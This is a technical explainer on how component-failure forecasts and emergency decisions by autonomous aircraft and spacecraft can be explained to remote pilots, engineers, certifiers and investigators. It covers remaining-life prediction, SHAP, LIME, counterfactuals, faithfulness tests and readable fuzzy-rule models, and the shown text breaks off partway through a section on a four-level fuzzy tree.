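# Explaining Component Failures and Ethically Disputed Decisions to the Human Overseers of Autonomous Aircraft and Spacecraft

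## The vehicles, the people who oversee them and the time they have

An autonomous aircraft or spacecraft chooses at least some of its own actions during a mission. *A Briefing on Metrics and Risks for Autonomous Decision-Making in Aerospace Applications*, by Frost, Goebel and Celaya, distinguishes autonomy from automation. An autopilot is automatic because it executes a plan exactly as programmed, while an autonomous guidance system can choose an action without outside influence. Small survey drones, larger unmanned aircraft and planetary probes are all autonomous to some degree.

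Such a vehicle may have to decide what to do when one of its parts is wearing out. Software on board estimates how long the part will last and selects a response, such as carrying on, turning back or landing at once. People remain answerable for the result. A remote pilot may have only seconds to accept or stop the response, and a year later an investigator may have to work out why the vehicle came down where it did. Both need a clear explanation of why the software forecast a failure. If the response endangered people, or treated some of them worse than others, they also need an explanation of what was wrong with it. The word "overseer" covers both people who watch the vehicle live and people who review its conduct afterwards.

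### From sensor readings to a forecast

Prognostics and health management, or health management for short, means detecting faults, identifying the failing part and forecasting when it will fail. It starts with sensor data. *On the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Aerospace Engineering* (Shenwai, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) describes how a flight data acquisition unit collects the readings on an airliner. Some are sent to the ground over a radio data link or WiFi, and others are stored on a memory card. Anomaly detection then compares the readings with a baseline of normal behaviour, and a poor baseline makes every later step unreliable.

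Diagnosis comes next, and it often leaves more than one possible failure. *Model-Based On-Board Decision Making for Autonomous Aircraft* (Schumann, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2019) describes NASA software with a table that links each test, such as whether the battery is above 16 volts, to the failures that could make the test fail. If a drone's three altitude sensors disagree, the table alone cannot identify the faulty one, so the software can command a short climb. The faulty sensor is the one whose reading stays constant while the other two rise.

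The last step is the forecast of remaining useful life, the time or number of flights before a component no longer does its job. Write $x(s)$ for the component's condition at time $s$, and let a threshold function $T$ equal 0 while the component works and 1 once it has failed. The remaining useful life at time $t$ is then

$$\text{RUL}(t) = \min\{s \ge t : T(x(s)) = 1\} - t.$$

The formula depends on future conditions, so its result is best given as a probability distribution rather than a date. *Why is the Remaining Useful Life Prediction Uncertain?* (Sankararaman and Goebel, 2013) traces the uncertainty to four sources. Sensors are noisy, so the part's present condition is not known exactly. The part's future workload and the weather it will face are also unknown, and Sankararaman and Goebel consider this the most important source. The model that turns load into wear is imperfect, and the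 calculation that combines these uncertainties is usually an approximation.

Sankararaman and Goebel also warn against choosing the distribution for convenience. They call it erroneous to assign a bell curve to remaining life, as some engineers do, because the shape has to come from carrying the separate uncertainties through the model. The early edge of the distribution usually matters more to an overseer than its middle. A bearing with an even chance of lasting another forty hours may also have a one-in-ten chance of failing within two, before a three-hour flight is over.

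Even a properly computed distribution can be wrong. In *Rethinking RUL Prediction*, Salinas-Camus, Goebel and Eleftheroglou (2025) trained two models on 64 simulated jet engines and tested them on 16 others with the same type of fault. One was a neural network, and the other was a hidden semi-Markov model, which treated each engine as passing through seven damage states and estimated how long it stayed in each. The true remaining life fell within the network's 95% intervals 98% of the time and within the semi-Markov model's 97% of the time. When the researchers tested both models on a set of engines that included a kind of fan wear absent from the training data, coverage dropped to 72% for the network and 82% for the semi-Markov model, and the typical error rose from about 34 operating cycles to about 82.

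On the second set, the network's 95% interval missed the true value 28% of the time, when an overseer would expect it to miss 5% of the time. The test used simulated engines and only two models, but unfamiliar faults are not unusual. *Criticality of Prognostics in the Operations of Autonomous Aircraft* (Vachtsevanos and Rajamani, 2023) lists the shortage of well-sampled data from faulty components among the field's main difficulties.

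We can find out why a model produced a particular forecast in two broad ways. One is to compute attributions, which are scores for how much each input moved the model's output away from a reference value. SHAP and LIME both compute these scores, and Salinas-Camus and colleagues used SHAP to find which engine sensors most affected their network's output.

A model is readable if a person can inspect its rules or intermediate quantities, so it doesn't need a second method to explain it. The semi-Markov model is an example, because an engineer can look up the damage state it has assigned to an engine. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) presents another.

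### From a forecast to an action

The time left before a component fails largely determines which responses are possible. Frost and colleagues explain that with milliseconds left, only the low-level control loop can react, perhaps by looking up a correction that engineers computed in advance. With seconds, the vehicle can shift work to other components. With more time, it can replan the mission. If the part is expected to outlast the mission, the forecast helps schedule maintenance.

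In flight the options often amount to a short fixed menu. The small rotorcraft in *Long-Duration Fully Autonomous Operation of Rotorcraft Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019) returns to its charging pad when the battery is low. When the battery is critically low it lands where it is, because the trip home has become too dangerous. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) sets out four responses for a drone over a city:

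- Hover, if an outside service drops out temporarily.
- Return to base, if communication is gone for good or an on-board failure still leaves the drone able to navigate.
- Make an emergency landing, if the drone has lost navigation but can still control its path.
- Stop the engines and open a parachute, if neither continued flight nor a safe emergency landing is possible.

NASA's Decision Maker, the planning component that Schumann and colleagues built, goes further and searches for a plan. It runs every two seconds. It ranks its options by how much they disturb the mission: follow the flight plan, reconfigure the aircraft (for example, by switching to a spare battery), skip a waypoint, divert to an emergency airport, land at the nearest safe point, or deploy the parachute. For each option, the software predicts the aircraft's state along the route, including battery drain, and checks it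 against the limits that the failure imposes. If a check fails, the software backtracks and tries the next option.

The team tested this on an eight-rotor drone by making its laser altimeter fail about two minutes into a survey flight. After the diagnostic climb, the software rejected the original plan because the survey needed precise altitude readings. The drone had no second laser altimeter, and the survey profile allowed no shortcuts. That left three emergency landing spots. Reaching the first meant crossing a fence, which required the broken sensor, and every route to the second passed through airspace reserved for other drones. The third needed a roundabout approach but broke no rule, so the drone flew there. This was one flight with one planted fault, and a safety pilot handled takeoff and landing. Still, the reasons for rejecting each option explain why the drone didn't go somewhere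 else, which is what an overseer is most likely to ask about a diversion.

Software can also give its forecast directly to a person. *Remaining Flying Time Prediction Implementing Battery Prognostics Framework for Electric UAV's* (Kulkarni, Hogge and Quach) describes NASA flight tests in which software warned the pilot of a one-third-scale aerobatic aircraft when its batteries were two minutes from 30% charge. The engineers required the alarm to sound no later than two minutes before that point in at least 90% of verification runs, and no earlier than three minutes before it in at least 90%. They deliberately biased the alarm towards sounding early, because a late alarm may leave too little charge to land, while an early one wastes some flying time. The 30% reserve covers at least two missed approaches.

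### Five kinds of overseer

The pilot in those tests had two minutes to do one job, but other overseers have different jobs and far more time. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates, not legal limits.

| Overseer | What they decide | Time they have |
|---|---|---|
| Remote pilot | Whether to let the vehicle's choice stand or take over | Seconds, sometimes a few minutes |
| Flight controller | Whether to change the mission or send new commands | Minutes to hours; in deep space, often too late for the event itself |
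| Maintenance engineer | Whether to inspect the part, replace it or return it to service | Hours or days |
| Certifier | Whether a design may fly, and within what limits | Months |
| Investigator | What caused an accident and what should change | Months |

Distance can make it impossible for flight controllers to intervene in time. Mars is between roughly 55 and 400 million kilometres from Earth, and radio signals travel about 300,000 kilometres a second, so a message takes about 3 minutes one way when the planets are closest and about 22 when they are farthest apart. If a valve on a Mars orbiter begins to stick at noon when the planets are farthest apart, controllers see the first sign of it at 12:22, and a command they send immediately arrives at 12:44. If the valve fails within ten minutes, the spacecraft has to deal with the problem alone, and the controllers can only review what it did.

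### Approving, supervising and auditing

A person can oversee a vehicle's decision as an approver, a supervisor or an auditor. An approver must agree before the vehicle acts. A supervisor watches a vehicle that will act without approval, and can override it. An auditor examines the action afterwards and can change only what happens next time. Frost and colleagues reproduce a ten-level scale, based on the work of the engineer Thomas Sheridan, in which the boundaries between these roles fall at neighbouring levels. At level 5 the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it allows the human a limited time to stop the action, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the human.

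A supervisor's power to override a machine helps only if the supervisor knows what the machine is doing. Frost and colleagues recount a 1991 accident in which ice from the wings of an SAS airliner entered its engines just after takeoff. The pilots throttled back a surging engine, but an automatic system was increasing the throttle as the aircraft climbed. They had never heard of this system because the airline itself did not know it was there. The added surges eventually destroyed the engines, and the crew had to crash-land, but no one died.

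People can also override good advice. In a simulator study that Frost and colleagues summarise, software ranked emergency runways for airline crews. In one scenario, some crews chose a longer runway in worse weather over the top-ranked one, and almost all of those flights ended in a fatal simulated crash.

Regulators draw similar lines. In a September 2026 paper for the Asia-Pacific region's civil aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), describes four levels of AI according to the relationship between the system and its human user:

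- Level 0, non-decisional information automation: AI supports the automated gathering and analysis of information, with no direct user interaction and no link to decision-making.
- Level 1, augmentation and assistance: AI helps people gather information, analyse it or decide.
- Level 2, cooperation or collaboration: the system makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight.
- Level 3, advanced automation: the system may operate with limited or no human intervention in real time.

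Approving mostly corresponds to level 1 and supervising to level 2, while at level 3 auditing may be the only role left. These roles match the levels only loosely, since EASA's levels describe whole systems and a single aircraft can carry several. EASA also cautions that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself, and suggests that authorities ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

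### One failing fuel pump

An invented case shows how differently these people would approach the same event. An unmanned cargo aircraft is 70 minutes from its base when fuel pressure starts to fall and the pump motor draws more current than usual. The diagnosis is either a worn pump or a blocked filter. The median forecast is that the pump will last five more hours, but there is a 5% chance that it will fail within 40 minutes. The software rejects the flight home and turns the aircraft towards a small airfield 25 minutes away, on a route that crosses the edge of a town.

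The remote pilot has perhaps ten seconds before the turn begins. She wants to know how bad the problem could be, how soon, and what the aircraft will do if she doesn't intervene. Showing her only the five-hour median would be a poor choice, because the 40-minute figure is the one that justifies the diversion. The flight controller has a little longer and needs to know whether the airfield is free, whether the new route crosses anyone else's airspace, and whether another aircraft can take over the delivery.

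By the next morning the pump is on a maintenance engineer's bench, where it may well pass every test. Shenwai and colleagues describe this "no fault found" problem as persistent in aircraft maintenance. The engineer then has to choose between a clean test and a worrying forecast, and would like to know which readings produced the forecast. A forecast based mainly on motor current is a reason to open up the motor, while one based mainly on pressure is a reason to check the filter and the pressure sensor first.

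A certifier deciding whether the aircraft type may fly cares less about this pump than about how well the forecast will work for the next thousand. The certifier needs to know how often the forecast comes too late, whether its stated 5% holds for faults that were missing from the training data, and whether a pilot can do anything sensible in ten seconds.

If the pump had failed early and the aircraft had come down in the town, the investigator would need to reconstruct which readings and forecasts the software had at each moment, which of them the pilot saw, and which other routes the software rejected and why. The people who live under the route would also want to know whether the software took the risk to them into account at all.

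## Tracing a failure forecast to sensor readings

The forecast for the cargo aircraft's fuel pump might come from a neural network, which combines the pump's sensor readings using thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Nobody can tell from those numbers why the forecast was five hours for one pump and fifty for another, so engineers use a second method to compute attributions for the trained network.

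*Opportunities for Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Aerospace Predictive Maintenance*, a 2020 conference paper by Shukla, Fan and Jennions, argues for tracing failure forecasts to sensor readings because people will not use a prediction they don't trust. It separates local explanations, which cover one forecast or a group of similar ones, from global explanations, which cover the whole model. A local explanation can be more accurate because even a complicated model is often nearly linear over a small range of inputs. Maintenance engineers and investigators mostly need local explanations, since they are dealing with one pump. LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) both provide them and work on any kind of model.

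### How SHAP divides up a forecast

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the gap between this engine's forecast and a reference forecast among the sensors. It uses a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

Take an engine with one temperature sensor and one pressure sensor. The model forecasts its remaining life as:

- 120 flights with neither reading known
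- 70 flights with only the temperature known
- 100 flights with only the pressure known
- 40 flights with both known

The two readings together take 80 flights off the forecast. To divide the 80 between them, SHAP adds the readings one at a time. If temperature comes first, it lowers the forecast from 120 to 70 (−50), and pressure then lowers it to 40 (−30). If pressure comes first, its change is −20 and temperature's is −60. Neither order is more correct, so SHAP averages each reading's changes across the two orders. Temperature scores −55 and pressure scores −25, which add up to −80.

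Separately, the two readings lower the forecast by 50 and 20 flights, a total of 70. The remaining drop of 10 flights occurs because this model treats a hot engine with abnormal pressure as worse than the two problems added together. SHAP splits those 10 flights evenly between the two readings.

With $n$ sensors, the score of sensor $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

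$N$ is the set of all sensors, $S$ is a group of sensors whose readings are already known, and $v(S)$ is the forecast from that group alone. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the sensors in which exactly the sensors in $S$ come before sensor $i$. With two sensors, each fraction is one half.

A model can't run with a blank input, so "unknown" needs a definition. The usual approach is to fill in the missing readings from $B$ reference engines and average the resulting forecasts:

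$$v(S) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} f\big(x_S,\; r^{(b)}_{\text{rest}}\big).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_S$ is the engine's own readings from the sensors in $S$, and $r^{(b)}_{\text{rest}}$ is the readings from the other sensors, taken from reference engine $b$. *TGTV* (2026), which explains anomaly alerts in drone telemetry, applies the same idea to segments of a flight. It keeps some segments, replaces the others with background data from training, and averages over two background windows. Its scores can therefore identify a moment in the flight as well as a sensor.

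The scores add up to the gap whether or not the forecast is right. If the engine in the example really had 400 flights left, the mistaken forecast of 40 would get the same breakdown.

### Reference values and correlated sensors

Suppose the reference engines in the example were typical healthy ones. The operator could instead compare this engine with others that fly from desert airfields, which run almost as hot but have normal pressure. The full forecast is still 40 flights, because neither the engine nor the model has changed. The forecast from temperature alone is still 70, because the normal pressure is the same in both reference groups. The forecast with neither reading known becomes the one for a typical desert engine, say 75 flights, and the forecast from pressure alone becomes 45.

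Temperature now scores −5 and pressure −30, so pressure, which mattered less before, now matters most. Both sets of scores are correct, but the first explains why this engine is worse than a healthy one, and the second explains why it is worse than its desert neighbours. An engineer who sees "temperature: −55" on a display therefore also needs to see the reference group.

Correlated sensors cause a different problem. Many readings in a jet engine rise and fall together because the same air flows past all the sensors. Suppose we keep the healthy reference group but add a second temperature probe that always agrees with the first. If the software infers a missing probe's reading from the other probe, either one alone brings the forecast to 70 flights, and adding the other doesn't change it. Averaging over the six possible orders gives each probe and the pressure sensor about −27. Temperature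 scored more than twice as much as pressure before the second probe was added. Now all three sensors look equally important, although the second probe added no information.

The software may instead fill in a missing probe's reading from the reference engines and ignore the reading from its twin. The scores then depend on which probe the model uses. If a network learned to rely on the first probe, the software scores that probe −55 and the second 0. For a retrained copy that relies on the second probe, the scores are reversed, even though both networks make the same forecast. A score of 0 therefore does not mean that the probe registered nothing unusual.

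One remedy is to score the two probes as a single group, which restores the original −55 and −25. For aircraft maintenance, KN, Perrusquia and colleagues similarly suggest combining correlated sensors into composite health indicators in *Integrating Explainable AI into Two-Tier ML Models*. However, the group's score can't show that one of the two probes has started to drift.

### How LIME works

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It replaces the complicated model with a simple one that only has to be right near the case in question:

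1. Make many copies of the engine's readings and change each copy slightly.
2. Run the model on every copy and record its forecast.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the real readings.
4. Fit a simple model to the results, usually a linear equation with one coefficient per sensor.

A coefficient of −4 for temperature would mean that each extra degree lowers the forecast by about four flights. Multiplying the coefficient by the number of degrees above normal gives a score that an engineer can roughly compare with SHAP's.

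LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose the model's forecast stops falling once the temperature passes a certain point. For an engine well past that point, a degree more or less doesn't change the forecast, so LIME gives temperature a score near zero. SHAP compares the same engine with a healthy one and still gives temperature a score of −55. An engineer needs the SHAP score to understand why the forecast is so low, but LIME's score is better for checking whether cooling the engine by two degrees would change the forecast.

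LIME can also be wrong about the model. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out that LIME's scores describe the simple substitute, so a user has to know how closely the substitute matches the original near the case being explained. If the linear equation misses the model's forecasts on the nearby copies by 30 flights, its coefficients explain very little about the model.

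### Four questions about one forecast

Overseers who ask why a component is expected to fail may want to know any of four things. The table gives an example of each answer for the failing fuel pump, with invented figures.

| Question | What answers it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which reading moved the forecast? | Attribution | High motor current took two hours off the forecast |
| Which part is failing? | Diagnosis | Worn pump 70%, blocked filter 30% |
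| How certain is the forecast? | Uncertainty estimate | 5% chance of failure within 40 minutes |
| What would change it? | Counterfactual explanation | With 20% less fuel flow, the forecast would be seven hours |

An attribution shows which sensor readings influenced a forecast, but it doesn't identify the component causing the problem. The two are easy to confuse because sensors are often named after parts. For example, a pump motor may draw more current because its bearings are worn or because a blocked filter makes it work harder, and in both cases the attribution gives the score to motor current. The current sensor may also be faulty. Examining the network's internal features may not help either, because in opaque models these typically encode remaining life rather than the state of any particular component, according to *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*.

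Attributions also don't show how certain a forecast is. The neural network of Salinas-Camus and colleagues was overconfident on engines with an unfamiliar kind of wear, but SHAP would still have produced a complete set of scores for each of those forecasts.

A survival curve can express uncertainty by giving the probability that the part is still working at each future time. In *SurvCF(t)*, Karazian, Papapetrou and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate the chance of failure in each coming block of time, given that the part has survived until then. If those chances are 10%, 20% and 50% for the next three blocks, the probability of surviving all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%. Adding the survival probabilities for all the blocks and multiplying by the block length gives the expected remaining life.

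SHAP can divide any number a model produces among the sensor readings, so it can also explain uncertainty estimates. For the remote pilot with the failing pump, the useful scores would be those for the small chance of early failure, because that chance caused the diversion. Scores for the median forecast of five hours might rank the sensors differently.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have led to a different output. Karazian and colleagues built software that finds such changes for forecasts of remaining life. The user chooses a target, such as a forecast 20% longer than the current one, and marks which inputs an operator could control. The software then adjusts those inputs over the most recent data until the forecast reaches the target. It penalises large changes, sudden jumps and combinations of values far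 from the training data. Finally, it tests undoing the changes one input at a time, starting with the smallest, and keeps only those needed to reach the target.

The tests used two NASA datasets of simulated jet engines that many studies of remaining life use. C-MAPSS simulates engines running from a healthy state to failure under simplified conditions, with 21 sensors and three operating settings. N-CMAPSS is newer and simulates engines over flight profiles recorded on real commercial flights. On N-CMAPSS, the software reached a target of 5% or 10% more life for 92% of engines. It reached the 20% target for 77% of engines, the 30% target for 8%, and the 50% target for none. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 13 engines.

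On C-MAPSS, the success rate was 73% for the smallest target and between 53% and 60% for the others. At the 10% and 20% targets, only 20% of the altered histories passed a separate plausibility check, so at most one engine in five got an explanation that both worked and looked realistic.

The explanations weren't always short. To reach 10% more life on N-CMAPSS, the software changed about 82% of the inputs it was allowed to change. A list of small adjustments to nearly every control is hard for a maintenance engineer to act on, unlike a single instruction such as "reduce the load during climb".

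A longer forecast also doesn't prove that the engine would last longer. The software alters the record of the last 20 flights, which have already happened, and succeeds if the model then forecasts a longer life. Whether gentler flying from now on would add the extra flights it predicts depends on whether the model has learned what causes wear or only what tends to accompany it. Karazian and colleagues didn't test this, but researchers using simulated data could do so by rerunning the engine simulation with the suggested changes.

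### Testing attributions on jet engines

A plausible chart of scores may not match what the model computed. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on C-MAPSS with three small neural networks. Each network forecast an engine's remaining life from 30 cycles of sensor data, where a cycle stands for one flight. The best network on the simplest subset, a recurrent network called an LSTM, had a typical error of about 16 cycles.

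The researchers compared three ways of scoring each cell of the data, a cell being one sensor at one cycle:

- Integrated Gradients moves the data in small steps from a reference to the actual readings and adds up how strongly the forecast responds to each cell along the way.
- Occlusion blanks out three cycles of one sensor at a time and records how far the forecast falls.
- Attention uses weights from inside a Transformer, another type of network, that show which cycles it drew on most. As the researchers used them, these weights can pick out a time but not a sensor.

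To measure faithfulness, they blanked out the 20% of cells with the highest scores, which should move the forecast a lot if those cells drove it. Over 40 test engines, the forecast moved by about 36 cycles for Integrated Gradients, 35 for occlusion and 13 for attention. They then started from a blank window and restored only the top 20% of cells. This brought the forecast to within 12 cycles of the original for the first two methods but left it 39 cycles away for attention.

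This is good evidence against using attention weights to explain a forecast, but weaker evidence for the other two methods. The test blanks a cell by setting it to zero, which favors both of them, because occlusion computes its scores the same way and Integrated Gradients uses zero as its reference. Attention also ran on a different network from the other two. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how far the forecast moves when cells are blanked at random, so the results have no baseline.

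According to the 2025 survey, tests of this kind are severely limited as measures of faithfulness. One reason is that blanking produces data no real engine would send, such as a temperature that drops to average for three flights and then jumps back. The forecast may change because the data is unrealistic rather than because the blanked cells were important. SHAP has a related weakness, since it combines one engine's temperature with another's pressure.

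Nguyen and colleagues also tested stability by adding a little random noise to the readings, which barely changed the ranking of the cells. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.98 for all three methods, including attention, so stability doesn't prove that a chart is faithful.

Retraining changed the sensor rankings far more. The researchers trained the LSTM again on the same data, changing only the random starting point. The rankings from the two versions had a correlation of 0.63 for Integrated Gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. An engineer could therefore see different sensors highlighted after a routine software update, even if the engine had not changed. Swapped credit between correlated sensors would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not test for that cause.

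The methods' results also differed when the engines flew under six operating conditions instead of one. On two such subsets, with 20 engines each, blanking the cells that occlusion ranked highest moved the forecast by 61 and 52 cycles, while blanking those that Integrated Gradients ranked highest moved it by 42 and 35. Both methods were explaining the same network, so their top cells must have partly differed.

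Nguyen and colleagues recommend that such charts, when engineers will read them next to a work order, come with the model's accuracy, the results of the blanking test, and the agreement between retrained versions. They left out SHAP because scoring every cell would have taken too much computing, and they didn't test LIME. SHAP and LIME, the most widely used methods in aerospace work, therefore still haven't been checked this way on the field's standard engine data.

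### Landing gear faults

In a January 2025 paper, KN and colleagues at Cranfield University applied SHAP and LIME to a model that diagnoses faults in aircraft landing gear. The model does not forecast remaining life, so its output is closer to identifying which part is failing. In-flight fault data is rare and dangerous to collect, so they simulated the hydraulics that raise and lower the gear. They ran 370 failure scenarios in 12 categories, including pump failure, oil leakage, overheating and combinations of these, and added noise, drift and outliers to the readings.

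The software has two stages. The first replaces missing or corrupted readings with estimates from the other sensors, and the second classifies the result. The software was correct 97.2% of the time and detected 98.1% of the faults. About a fifth of the test scenarios were faulty, so labelling every scenario "healthy" would have been correct about 80% of the time. When some readings were corrupted or missing, accuracy fell by less than 3%, compared with almost 10% for earlier versions.

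The paper gives one worked example, an overheating and degraded hydraulic pump. According to SHAP, fluid about 15% hotter than its normal range added 0.12 to the probability of a fault, and a slightly slow pump added another 0.08. LIME identified the same two readings. A mechanic could use this result to check the cooling and then inspect the pump for wear. But this is a single example, and the researchers report no blanking test, no retraining test and no count of how often SHAP and LIME agreed in the other scenarios.

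The repair stage also complicates the explanations. If the pump speed sensor fails, the software estimates the speed from readings such as hydraulic pressure. SHAP may then give a high score to pump speed, although the information came from the pressure gauge. A mechanic would need to see which readings the software had estimated.

KN and colleagues title their system diagram a "conversational" pipeline and describe the work as a step towards machines that report their condition in natural dialogue. A language model could turn a score of "+0.12" into a sentence about hot hydraulic fluid, but the paper mentions language models only in its list of abbreviations and reports no test of one. A language model could also introduce errors, for instance by calling the hot fluid the cause of the fault when the score shows only that it raised the forecasting model's estimate.

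### Spacecraft telemetry

Spacecraft provide real data, but the data seldom include a known cause for each anomaly. *The Role of XAI in Transforming Aeronautics and Aerospace Systems* (Cantero, Galafate and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study that used LIME to explain examples of each type of anomaly in spacecraft telemetry. SHAP has been tested in more detail on Euclid, a European Space Agency telescope whose images degrade if its temperature drifts.

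In *Machine learning-driven Anomaly Detection and Forecasting for Euclid Space Telescope Operations*, Gómez, Vavrek and colleagues (2024) studied 11 temperatures on Euclid over six months, along with 35 other measurements such as motor currents, power use and the angle to the Sun. They trained two models for each temperature. The first predicted the temperature from its own recent values, and a large error marked an anomaly. The second predicted the size of that error from the other 35 measurements, and SHAP divided each prediction among those measurements. The resulting SHAP scores explain why a temperature was unusual, whereas scores for the first model would only explain why it was high or low.

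The largest anomaly in one of the temperatures came in June 2024, when the telescope's visible-light camera went into safe mode and stopped giving off its usual heat. SHAP assigned the most importance to a temperature elsewhere on the spacecraft one day earlier and to the current in the camera's shutter motor 10 and 30 minutes earlier. The one-day delay makes physical sense because heat takes time to spread. But the shutter motor may not have caused the anomaly, since the shutdown could have affected both the motor and the temperature.

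Gómez and colleagues make the same point in general terms, writing that SHAP does not establish causes and that measurements the model did not rely on might have predicted the anomaly just as well. They also trained the second model on data from the same weeks as the anomalies it was used to explain, so the scores do not show whether the pattern it found would hold for the next anomaly.

In *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2026) designed a method that could run on the spacecraft. They trained a neural network to compress and reconstruct normal readings from four reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn a satellite, on a European Earth observation mission. A poor reconstruction therefore signals an anomaly. To explain an alert, the software reduces the network's internal activity to 50 numbers, finds which of 50 typical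 patterns they resemble, and looks up the kind of anomaly that usually goes with that pattern. The operator gets a label, such as "step" or "spike", instead of a score for each sensor.

The researchers tested the method by adding five kinds of artificial disturbance to normal data. The labels were mostly right when a disturbance affected all the wheels. When it affected only one, the software also had to identify which. It did this correctly for spikes and random noise, but for the other three kinds it tended to pick the first wheel, regardless of which was affected. An operator who trusted that result might switch off a healthy wheel. Capelli and colleagues treat the bias as a useful discovery about the network, which it would be before launch, when engineers could still correct it.

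Locating a fault gets harder as the number of measurements grows. The *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (2024) scores detectors from 0 to 1 on how well they identify the affected channels. The best score was 1 on a small group of channels from one mission, but only 0.45 on that mission's full set.

### Computing explanations on board

Exact SHAP scores require a forecast for every possible group of inputs, and $n$ inputs form $2^n$ groups. *A model agnostic eXplainable AI based fuzzy framework* (2025) describes an 18-input neural network trained on C-MAPSS and uses SHAP to select the five most influential inputs for further analysis. This reduces the number of possible groups from 262,144 to 32. If each of the 18 sensors has 30 past readings, there are 540 inputs to score, which form too many groups for any computer to evaluate.

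Practical software therefore takes shortcuts, such as sampling a few of the possible orders. The drone method in *TGTV* samples four. In the two-sensor example, sampling only one order would give temperature a value of either −50 or −60, depending on the order. With more sensors, the values can depend even more on which orders are sampled.

Measured times for producing an explanation vary widely. Gómez and colleagues needed about two minutes for each of Euclid's temperatures, which is fast enough for controllers on the ground. The counterfactual software of Karazian and colleagues took between 1.2 and 2 seconds per engine. That would fit within a remote pilot's ten seconds, but it could use up a whole two-second planning cycle of NASA's Decision Maker. Computers on aircraft and spacecraft are also usually slower than researchers' desktop computers. KN and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP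 and LIME may be too slow for urgent decisions in flight, and suggest producing some explanations offline or less often.

A common reply is that the vehicle needs to compute explanations only for alerts. In Capelli and colleagues' system, the anomaly detector runs all the time, and the explanation step starts only when the detector flags a stretch of data. They set the threshold so that the detector flags fewer than one in a thousand normal stretches. A satellite that checked one stretch a minute would produce at most one or two needless explanations a day. Capelli and colleagues call the extra computing "marginal" but give no figures for time, memory or power.

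How much this saves depends on the number of false alarms. In the European Space Agency benchmark, most detectors tested on the small group of channels caught every anomaly, but none scored above 0.004 for precision, which falls as false alarms increase. Such a detector would trigger the explanation step repeatedly. Alerts also tend to come when the on-board computer is busiest, because a failing part may require a new diagnosis and a new route at the same time.

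If the software missed a failing pump, it gave no alert and so no explanation, but an investigator will still want to know why the forecast stayed long. A team on the ground can compute that explanation later, so the vehicle doesn't have to do it in flight. The team will need the original readings, the exact version of the model, the reference data and, if the software sampled the orders, the random seed.

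## Failure forecasts from models that can be read rule by rule

Engineers don't need attributions if they can read the forecasting model itself. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use readable models for such decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Her examples come mostly from criminal justice and healthcare, but most of her reasoning also applies to engines.

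### The argument for readable models

Rudin argues that a separate explanation can't match an opaque model everywhere, because if it did, we could discard the model and use the explanation instead. A person reading the explanation can't tell where the two differ. If they agree 90% of the time, a mechanic looking at one forecast doesn't know whether it is among the 10% where they disagree.

Even an explanation that reproduces every output can give the wrong reasons. US courts use a commercial program, COMPAS, to predict whether people will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history in the data. Correlated engine sensors could mislead an engineer in the same way.

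Explanations can also leave out too much. Rudin shows two heat maps of the same photograph, one highlighting the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look almost identical. Opaque models are hard to combine with outside information. A mechanic who knows that a pump took in debris last week can't tell how much to shorten its predicted life without knowing what the model already accounts for. If the forecast looks wrong, an engineer has to troubleshoot both the forecasting model and the model that explains it.

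Readable models also need to be accurate, because a clear account of a bad forecast is of little use. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth, particularly for structured data with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the forecasts far more.

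Her first premise applies more directly to LIME than to SHAP, since LIME builds a substitute model while exact SHAP scores always add up to the real model's output. The reply about accuracy is harder to apply to engine data, which arrives as long streams of readings that someone has to turn into meaningful features before a simple model can use them.

### A tree with four levels

*An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, by Hugo Henry and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati, tests the argument on 99 simulated engines from N-CMAPSS, which make 7,473 flights in total. For each flight, the model receives only the average cruise readings from 13 sensors. The researchers correct these averages for operating conditions and smooth them over recent flights.

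The simulated engine has a fan, two compressors and two turbines, mounted on two shafts. The high-pressure shaft carries one compressor and one turbine. The low-pressure shaft carries the fan and the other compressor and turbine. The model works upward from the sensors through four levels:

1. **Component health.** Ten small sets of rules, each using three sensors, estimate the efficiency and the flow capacity of the five components. Zero means healthy, and more negative values mean more wear.
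2. **Component damage.** A fixed conversion turns the health estimates into a damage score from 0 to 1 for each component.
3. **Shaft damage.** More rules combine the components' scores into one score for each shaft.
4. **Remaining life.** A last set of rules converts the two shaft scores into a number of flights.

The rules are fuzzy, which means that a reading can partly satisfy a condition. A temperature might count as 80% "high" and 20% "medium". Each rule $r$ has a fixed output $\beta_r$ and a weight $w_r$, found by multiplying together the degrees to which its conditions hold. The estimate is the weighted average

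$$y = \sum_r w_r \beta_r, \qquad \sum_r w_r = 1.$$

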